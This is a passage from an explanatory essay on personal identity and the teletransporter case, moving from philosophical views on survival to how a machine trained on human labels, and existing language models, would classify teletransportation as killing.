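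The drawback is that the facts about survival may no longer settle what anybody should do. Suppose Mary is in a coma, and Jeremy must decide whether she has an operation that she would survive by his standard but not by her own. Miller replies that such decisions ought to be hard, and suggests that Jeremy could treat Mary's standard as he would someone's taste in food. If Herbert hates Vegemite, Jenny should not serve it to him, however much she likes it. By the same reasoning, Jeremy should refuse the operation, although Miller leaves open whether Jeremy's own standard should also count.

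### Can an attitude keep someone alive?

Many people will object that survival cannot depend on how anyone feels about it. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* illustrates the objection with a story. A traveller reaches a world where the inhabitants behead each person at a certain age, and everyone expects to live on as a particular eagle-like creature. The traveller is approaching that age and hears of a herb that would make him expect this too. If attitudes determine whether someone survives, it seems that he should eat the herb and live on as one of these creatures, which is absurd.

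Miller considers four replies. One is to accept that the herb would save him, but this implies that nobody could ever be wrong about his own survival, which Miller rejects. Another is that the herb would alter his mind so much that he would not survive eating it. But the inhabitants would still survive their beheadings and still be infallible about their own survival.

Miller prefers the other two replies, which limit how far people's attitudes determine whether they survive. According to the first, looking forward to a creature's experiences in the relevant sense partly involves expecting that it will remember one's life. If the eagles remember nothing, the inhabitants do not really have the attitude they think they have. According to the second, survival requires psychological continuity, and attitudes determine only the remaining conditions. Both replies explain how a whole community can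 be wrong about whether its members survive.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller set a broader limit by counting an attitude only if a fully informed and ideally rational person could have it. This rules out surviving as a dustbin, because a dustbin has no experiences, and a person who understood this could not look forward to being one.

These limits have a drawback. If survival requires psychological continuity, Jeremy is wrong that Mary could survive brain death, and so are the people who said they would feel the injections after doctors had erased their minds. The theory then allows either answer about the teletransporter but only one about Williams's torture story. Without that requirement, a prisoner who cared only about continuity of mind would have no selfish reason to fear torture once his captor had wiped his memories. Someone in his body would still scream in pain, and it is hard to believe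 that whether the prisoner feels that pain depends on what he cared about the day before.

Longenecker likewise finds it hard to accept that attitudes could determine what conscious beings survive. Miller and Braddon-Mitchell had compared people to nations, which exist only because of laws and customs and can change their borders when those change. Longenecker replies that the comparison does not cover the beings we are worried about, because a nation's citizens are conscious but the nation is not. The philosopher Trenton Merricks raised the related problem that conventions can hardly create people, since it takes people to create conventions. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller answered that simpler creatures have something like conventions, as squirrels do when they store nuts for the winter. In Longenecker's counterexample, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule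 human being in a world that has never contained any creature with attitudes. Such a being could presumably think, though no earlier attitudes brought it about.

Longenecker's compromise is that attitudes settle Priya's first question, whether the machine will work as intended, but not her second, whether it would really be her. In the second question, "I" refers to whatever is doing the thinking, and her attitudes make no difference to what that thing survives. Longenecker still concludes that she may go. Perhaps only momentary slices of a life think, so the thinker would not last even if she stayed at home. Or perhaps many overlapping thinkers share her seat. One would end with her body, one would continue either way, and one would continue only if she made the trip. She cannot know which she is, so the reasons for and against going cancel out. An animalist would reject both possibilities,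 because on that view there is one thinker in the seat, a human animal, and the scanner kills it.

### If the question is empty

Parfit would say of Martha and Phyllida what he said of fission, that the question of whether they survive is empty once all the other facts are known. "She travelled to Mars" and "she died and a replica took her place" would describe the same outcome, so survey answers could not show which is true. Conativists such as Braddon-Mitchell and Miller agree that there is no deeper fact, but they think Phyllida is right to expect death, because her own concerns make it true that she would die. For Parfit, having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, so Phyllida has little reason to be afraid, even if she prefers to call it dying.

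## What would a machine learn about killing from these judgements?

Developers often teach a machine a category by example. People label descriptions of cases, here as "killing" or "not killing", and a training program adjusts the machine until its answers match theirs. The developers hope the machine will then classify new cases as people would. But a machine could match people's labels for every ordinary case and still answer either way about the teletransporter.

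### Two rules that fit the same examples

In almost every known killing, the victim's body stops working, the victim's mind ends, and nobody carries on the victim's life, so we can't tell from these examples which of the three makes the act a killing. The rule could be that killing a person means ending the life of a human organism, or that it means ending someone's psychological continuity.

| Case | "Ending the organism" | "Ending psychological continuity" | Usual label |
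|---|---|---|---|
| A man stabs a rival, who dies | Killing | Killing | Killing |
| A nurse poisons a patient, who dies | Killing | Killing | Killing |
| A driver breaks a cyclist's leg | Not killing | Not killing | Not killing |
| A technician teletransports a traveller | Killing | Not killing | Disputed |

More examples of stabbings would not help a machine choose between the two rules. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between the rules after seeing some labels are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times more probable one rule makes those labels than the other does. Both rules predict the labels in ordinary cases equally well, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same however many of these labels the machine sees.

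The machine's answer about the teletransporter therefore depends on what made it favour one rule at the start. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) proposes a formal way to set such starting odds, and mentions teleportation as a case on which theories of the self disagree. It gives each theory a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses the theory. If the organism rule were ten bits shorter than the psychological rule, it would start with 1,024 times the weight, and a machine that reasoned this way would be almost certain that the teletransporter kills.

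But the length of a program depends on the programming language. The organism rule is short in a language with a built-in command for "living body", and the psychological rule is short in one with a built-in command for "memory". The machine's near-certainty would then come from its builders' choice of language, which has nothing to do with killing.

The same paper argues that no real experiment can test theories of the self the way physicists test theirs. That may be true of whether the traveller survives, but a developer who only wants a machine to match human verdicts has an easier task, because people can also label unusual cases, some of which are real.

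### Real cases that pull the rules apart

A patient under general anaesthesia loses consciousness for hours, and nobody thinks the anaesthetist has killed her. This rules out the idea that any interruption of consciousness is a death, which matters because the teletransported traveller also blacks out. The case does not help to choose between the two rules in the table, since the patient keeps both her living body and her memories.

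The psychological rule and the organism rule give different verdicts in cases of permanent unconsciousness. A patient in a permanent vegetative state breathes without help and may live for years, but will never have another thought or experience. Suppose an attacker beats a man into this condition, and a year later a stranger gives him a lethal injection. Under the psychological rule, the attacker killed him and the stranger killed nobody. Under the organism rule, only the stranger killed him. This matches how courts would normally treat the two acts, with the beating a grave assault for as long as the victim's body lived and the injection a homicide.

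Brain death is harder to classify. In most countries, doctors can declare a patient dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. A doctor who then switches off the ventilator has not legally killed anyone. The psychological rule fits this label. The organism rule fits it only if the body, which can still digest food and heal wounds, is no longer a living organism, and specialists disagree about that.

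These cases give good reason to drop the psychological rule, but a machine trained on them would not have to classify teletransportation as killing. It could learn a third rule, that killing means ending the life of an organism whose mind does not continue anywhere. This rule also gives the usual labels to the stabbing, the beating and the injection, and it implies that the technician kills nobody.

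| | The mind continues | The mind has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **The body lives** | Ordinary life, anaesthesia | Permanent unconsciousness |
| **The body dies** | Teletransportation | Ordinary death |

Real events fall into only three of the four boxes. As far as anyone can observe, nobody's mind has ever continued after their body died, so there is no agreed example to show how people would label such a case.

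Belief in an afterlife may come closest to providing a case of killing in which the mind survives. A Christian may think that a murdered friend is in heaven with her memories and character intact, and still call what happened to her murder. But the friend cannot go home to her children, whereas the man teletransported to Mars can call his that evening. The Christian might call her death murder because she was separated from the people in her life, rather than because her body died.

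### Surviving and being killed

To learn whether people would call teletransportation killing, researchers have to ask them. The surveys and experiments on teletransportation asked whether the traveller survives, which person he is, or where he is, but not whether anyone killed him. Answers about survival are only a substitute, because a killing also requires a killer, an act that causes the death, and a victim.

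In Parfit's story, the narrator presses the green button himself. If he dies, the closest ordinary description may be that he killed himself by accident, since he expected to wake up on Mars. The attendant who showed him to the cubicle doesn't seem to have killed him. If the attendant had pressed the button while the narrator was asleep, more people would probably say that the attendant killed him, although the machine would have done the same thing to his body. Two philosophers who both vote for "death" might therefore disagree about whether there was a killing and who did it.

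On the psychological view, whether a technician on Earth kills the traveller by pressing the button depends on what a receiver on Mars does three minutes later. If the signal never arrives, everyone would agree that the traveller is dead, and most would say that the technician or the machine had killed him. On the psychological view, the same act kills nobody when the signal gets through.

Heart surgeons do something similar when they stop a patient's heart and restart it an hour later. If the heart starts again, the surgeon has not killed anyone, and if it does not, the patient died in surgery. An animalist would answer that a pump keeps the patient alive as one organism throughout, while the traveller's organism is gone before the signal leaves Earth.

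Substituting "not killing" for "survived" can go wrong even with simple answers. In the plain version of De Freitas and Rips's laboratory story, 21 of 88 people identified with the copy, alone or along with the original, although they had read that the scientists "kill the original you". A developer who made that substitution would record those 21 people as denying a killing that the story had described.

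A machine could also make mistakes in the other direction. "Killing" suggests blame to most people, while "dying" doesn't. A follower of Parfit could agree that the traveller stops existing and still refuse to call the technician a killer.

A direct study would give the same participants one story and ask separately whether the traveller is still alive, whether the technician caused a death, whether the technician killed anyone, and whether the technician did wrong. It could vary who presses the button, whether the traveller knows how the machine works, and whether the signal arrives. If answers to the first question predicted answers to the others, the existing data on survival could be used in place of data on killing. Otherwise, a machine would need to be trained on separate judgements about killing.

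### Turning a split vote into a label

Suppose a developer ignores this gap and labels each philosopher's vote for "death" as "killing". Of the philosophers who endorsed one of the two answers in 2020, 53.2 per cent (631) chose death and 46.8 per cent (555) chose survival. If the developer keeps only the majority answer, the machine receives the label "killing", just as it would for a stabbing, and cannot learn that almost half the voters disagreed.

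The label is also fragile. If 39 of the 631 had voted the other way, it would have been "not killing". The 2009 votes, treated in the same way, give 53.7 per cent for survival, so a machine trained on them would have learned that teletransportation does not kill. The lay experiments also give conflicting labels, "not killing" for Derek's trip to Venus and "killing" for the laboratory story.

Two randomly chosen voters would disagree with probability 2 × 0.468 × 0.532, or 49.8 per cent, since either could be the one who chose survival. The maximum with two possible answers is 50 per cent.

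Developers seldom have 1,186 labels for a case, and three is common. If p is the share who choose death, a panel of three random voters has a majority for death with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 0.532, this is 54.8 per cent, so about 45 per cent of panels would label the machine harmless. About a quarter of all panels would be unanimous (0.532³ + 0.468³ = 0.253), and their records would not show that the case was controversial.

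A developer who saw only the percentages also could not tell what kind of disagreement produced them. Suppose that the developer pools the 50 people who read Derek's story with the 88 who read the plain laboratory story. Forty-three of the first group and 21 of the second gave an answer on which the traveller survives, so the pooled result is 64 out of 138, or 46.4 per cent for survival and 53.6 per cent against. That is almost the same as the philosophers' vote. But the philosophers split over a single question, while the lay readers largely agreed within each group and the two groups had read different stories.

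### What to do when annotators disagree

Annotators, the people who label examples for a machine, disagree about many things besides teletransporters. Developers can handle this disagreement in several ways, and the right one depends on which of the four earlier explanations applies.

Majority voting works well for correcting mistakes about a fact. If five people look at a blurred photograph and four see a bicycle, the fifth is probably wrong, and discarding that label improves the data. But the method works only if people's mistakes are independent, and philosophers' mistakes about the teletransporter probably are not.

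A developer can instead keep the whole distribution and train the machine to predict the share of people who would give each answer. A common training method penalises the machine by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each annotator's actual answer. If the machine gives "killing" a probability q, its average penalty on the philosophers' votes is −0.532 ln q − 0.468 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at about 0.69, when q is 0.532. At q = 0.99 the penalty is about 2.16, because the machine gives a probability of only 1 per cent to the answer that almost half the voters chose. If the training data contained only the majority label, the penalty at q = 0.99 would be only 0.01, and further training would push the machine closer to certainty.

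Keeping the distribution therefore stops the machine from learning false confidence. A prediction of 53 per cent means that about half of such people would judge that the traveller dies, not that the traveller has a 53 per cent chance of dying.

#### Modelling each annotator

If people have different concepts of a person, or if their own attitudes help to settle what they survive, averaging their answers removes the information that matters. A better method is to train the machine to predict each annotator's answer from that person's other answers or from a description of them. This fits the conativist view particularly well, because on that view other people's attitudes are mostly irrelevant to whether Phyllida survives.

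Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well language models imitate individual philosophers. They collected the public profiles of 277 professionals, with details such as specialism and doctoral university, and asked seven models to answer the 2020 PhilPapers questions as each of these people would. With answers coded from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance per question was 0.062 among the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the imitations, so the human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large.

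The models also relied on stereotypes. Four of them predicted that specialists in the philosophy of biology would be, on average, about 43 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold the biological view of personal identity. Among the real philosophers in the sample, the difference was 11.4 points and not significant, though the sample had fewer than five such specialists. The full 2020 survey found no significant effect either. A machine that used these imitations to predict who thinks the teletransporter kills would probably overestimate how many philosophers of biology do.

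Part of the missing variety may come from how Shi and Haupt collected the answers. They set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so the model always gave its most probable answer. If a model correctly estimated that each of the 277 philosophers had a 53 per cent chance of choosing death, it would answer death for all 277, and the variance would be zero. Reading off the model's probabilities, or sampling from them many times, would give a more accurate picture of disagreement. Shi and Haupt list the effect of temperature as a question for future work.

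They also tried to improve one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it on 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers. Each example paired a philosopher's actual position with its opposite, and they trained the model to prefer the actual one. Afterwards, the connections between the model's answers to different questions looked more like those among humans. But the variety in its answers shrank further, from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

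Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have had too few examples, or that this kind of training favours a single "correct" position. Another possible reason is that the training answers came from the 2009 survey and lacked explicit demographic details. If a model cannot tell one philosopher from another, the best it can do is learn the more common answer, which amounts to majority voting.

An earlier study, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), had a more encouraging result. It used a language model to impersonate each of 535 people, mostly physicists and philosophers, who had taken a survey about the philosophy of science. Each imitation rated the same 30 statements as the real person, and on average the imitations' views were close to the humans'. The two studies are compatible, because a group of imitations can have the right average and still vary too little, and for a question that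 divides people, like the teletransporter, the average is less useful than the variation.

#### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, a machine learns to predict how individual annotators would label a case. The developer then specifies who should sit on an imaginary jury, and the machine predicts how that jury would vote. Any set of labels reflects somebody's choice of annotators, and this method has the advantage of making the choice explicit.

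When a developer collects judgements about the teletransporter, the choice of jurors matters less than the choice of story they read. Suppose a jury has twelve philosophers, each of whom would choose one of the two answers. On average, about 6.1 would choose survival if they came from the comparable departments in the 2020 survey, and about 5.3 if they came from the other philosophers surveyed, so the verdict of any one jury would mostly be luck. Among lay participants, about 10.3 in twelve treated the replica as the traveller after reading Derek's story, compared with at most 2.9 after reading the plain laboratory story.

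A jury suits a community whose members have different concepts of survival but have to act together, for instance if a government had to decide whether to license teletransporters. Its verdict would be a fair decision about what to permit, as an election is, but it would give people who voted against it no reason to think they had been wrong about survival.

#### Sending the case to a person

The machine can also decline to answer and pass the case to someone else. This is sensible when a mistake would be fatal and nobody has to decide quickly. It helps most when people disagree because the question is unclear, since a person can ask what the technician meant by "the same person" or whether the scanner destroys the original.

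Deciding which cases to send to people is difficult. The machine could send the ones it is uncertain about, but people may not be uncertain about the same cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared language models with three human annotators who classified the philosophical leanings of court opinions. Annotators and models could choose one of two directions or "Unknown/Hard to Say". The paper compared each model with each annotator separately instead of with the majority. For most models, the most common of three types of mismatch was one in which the annotator chose a direction and the model chose "hard to say". A model like this would send people many cases that they found clear.

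The rate at which human annotators disagree is a better signal, but it can also fail. Two random readers would disagree about 24 per cent of the time on Derek's story, about 36 per cent on the plain laboratory story, and 50 per cent on the philosophers' question. A developer who sends a case to a person only when this figure is above 40 per cent would send the philosophers' question but neither story, even though the stories produce opposite labels for what may be the same kind of event. To notice the problem, the developer has to label several versions of each case and compare them.

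In the legal study, human annotators read the court's opinion and the dissent together when they classified these opinions. Every model agreed with them more often when it also received both texts than when it received each one alone. Somebody who has just read about the New Scanner might likewise judge Simple Teletransportation differently from somebody who has not, so a developer should record which stories each annotator saw in order to interpret the labels.

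| Why people disagree | Method that fits best | Difficulty with the teletransporter |
|---|---|---|
| Some are wrong about a fact | Majority vote | Their mistakes are not independent |
| They read the question differently | Send the case to a person and reword it | Clearer wording may leave most of the split in place |
| They have different concepts | Model each annotator, or choose a jury | The answers also change with the story |
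| There is no fact beyond their attitudes | Model each annotator, and ask the traveller | Travellers may not know their own attitudes |
| The cause is unknown | Keep the distribution | The percentages do not reveal the cause |

Several of these causes probably apply at once, so it would be useful to have every method available. A developer could use any of them later if the data included every annotator's answer and the exact story and question, but not if it included only the label "killing".

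### How language models answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from more than labelled cases such as stabbings. Their training text includes Parfit, Star Trek and many arguments about both, and their developers then train them further on human preferences. People have asked several of these models the teletransporter question, though not in a carefully controlled experiment.

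*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave five models the survey's main questions in early 2025 and asked how each would answer "if you had opinions on them". *Does the teleporter kill you or are you the same person afterwards*, a later poll by Opper, a company that sells AI software, gave six models a choice between "Killed" and "Same person" and let them debate.

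| Developer | Survey question: survival or death? | Opper's question: killed or same person? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: death | GPT-5.4: killed |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: survival | Claude Opus 4.6: killed |
| Google | Gemini 1.5: survival | Gemini 3.1 Pro: killed |
| xAI | Grok-2: survival | Grok 4.1 Fast: same person |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: survival | Not asked |
| Moonshot AI | Not asked | Kimi K2.5: killed |
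| Perplexity | Not asked | Sonar Pro: killed, after first choosing "same person" |

Four of five models chose survival in the earlier poll, and five of six chose "killed" in the later one. The word "kill" alone may not explain the change, because the polls also used different answer options, procedures and generations of models. Sonar Pro was the only model to switch during the debate, so most models had already chosen "killed" before it. Developers have since released newer models.

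Opper's two answers are not opposites, and a follower of Parfit could reject both. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, went further than the question required. Their responses called destroying the original "murder" without discussing who pressed the button, whether the traveller agreed, or whether the operator believed that the traveller would arrive. They based their verdict on the operator only on the conclusion that the traveller dies.

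All five responses for "killed" used the duplication argument, that the machine could build a replica without destroying the original. GPT-5.4 wrote that one person "cannot literally become two numerically identical people", a premise most of Weaver and Turri's participants would reject. The models' answers look more like what philosophers have written about the teletransporter than what lay people think about it. Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model to disagree, used the other familiar argument, that the body replaces its atoms anyway.

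In the earlier poll, GPT-4o chose the psychological view of personal identity but answered that the teletransporter kills the traveller, a combination that many philosophers also hold. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 also chose the psychological view, but drew the more obvious conclusion that the traveller survives. Fewer than half of philosophers hold the psychological view.

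Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn found this uniformity across the whole 2020 survey when he gave its questions to a variety of models. The models often agreed with each other where philosophers disagreed, even though companies market some of them as having very different outlooks. Freeborn advises caution about calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers when pressed in conversation.

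The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models questionnaires about reality, human nature and morality, and point out that the models are not independent respondents because they share training data and methods. If a developer used Opper's six models as annotators, the label would be "killing" with 83 per cent support, and two models picked at random would disagree only a third of the time, compared with half the time for two philosophers. A machine trained on those labels would learn that the question is nearly settled.

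### Would rewording change a model's answer?

The two polls don't show what a machine would learn, but related experiments give some idea. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that language models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely matched human ratings. The researchers then made small changes to the wording that altered the meaning. People changed their ratings, but the models' ratings hardly moved, especially those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so the match weakened. For example, the models rated setting traps for cats and setting traps for rats as equally unacceptable, while people rated them differently.

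If newer models behave this way, they might give the same answer to Derek's trip and the laboratory killing, because both are recognisable as the teletransporter case. They would then look more consistent than people without having resolved anything. But the same paper cites evidence that models are prone to framing effects, in which how a choice is presented changes the answer, so a model could just as easily give the two stories different answers, as people do.

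Small changes elsewhere in the prompt can matter too. Lopez-Sola and colleagues added one sentence giving the model an identity, such as "You are a philosopher" or "You are a tax accountant". The philosopher sentence changed few answers overall, but it moved the models toward the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual. Nobody asked these models about teletransportation, but a model that leans toward that view might be more inclined to say that a soul could be left behind. A developer who wrote "You are a philosopher" to get expert answers might therefore change the answers unintentionally.

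Training after the initial phase can also change a model's answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Before this training, the model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do. Afterwards, its ratings fell below the human range. A finished model's output about killing may therefore come partly from this later training rather than from the human judgements in its original training text.

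A proper test would ask the same models about one case in many wordings, repeating each wording many times. It could follow the design of *MillStone* (2025), which measured language models' positions on controversial issues using six neutral prompts with 15 trials of each. Repetition matters because a single answer may be unrepresentative. In *LLMs' views on philosophy 2026* (2026), another post that put the PhilPapers questions to models, GPT-4o rejected immortality in only four of five runs.

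*MillStone* also found that every model it tested on all the issues took the "pro" side more often than the "con" side. The "pro" side may have been more reasonable on most issues, but models may also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. A test of the teletransporter should allow for this, for example by asking "Does the machine kill the traveller?" in some runs and "Does the traveller survive?" in others. If a model usually answered yes to both, its answers would show the effect of the question's wording and nothing about killing.
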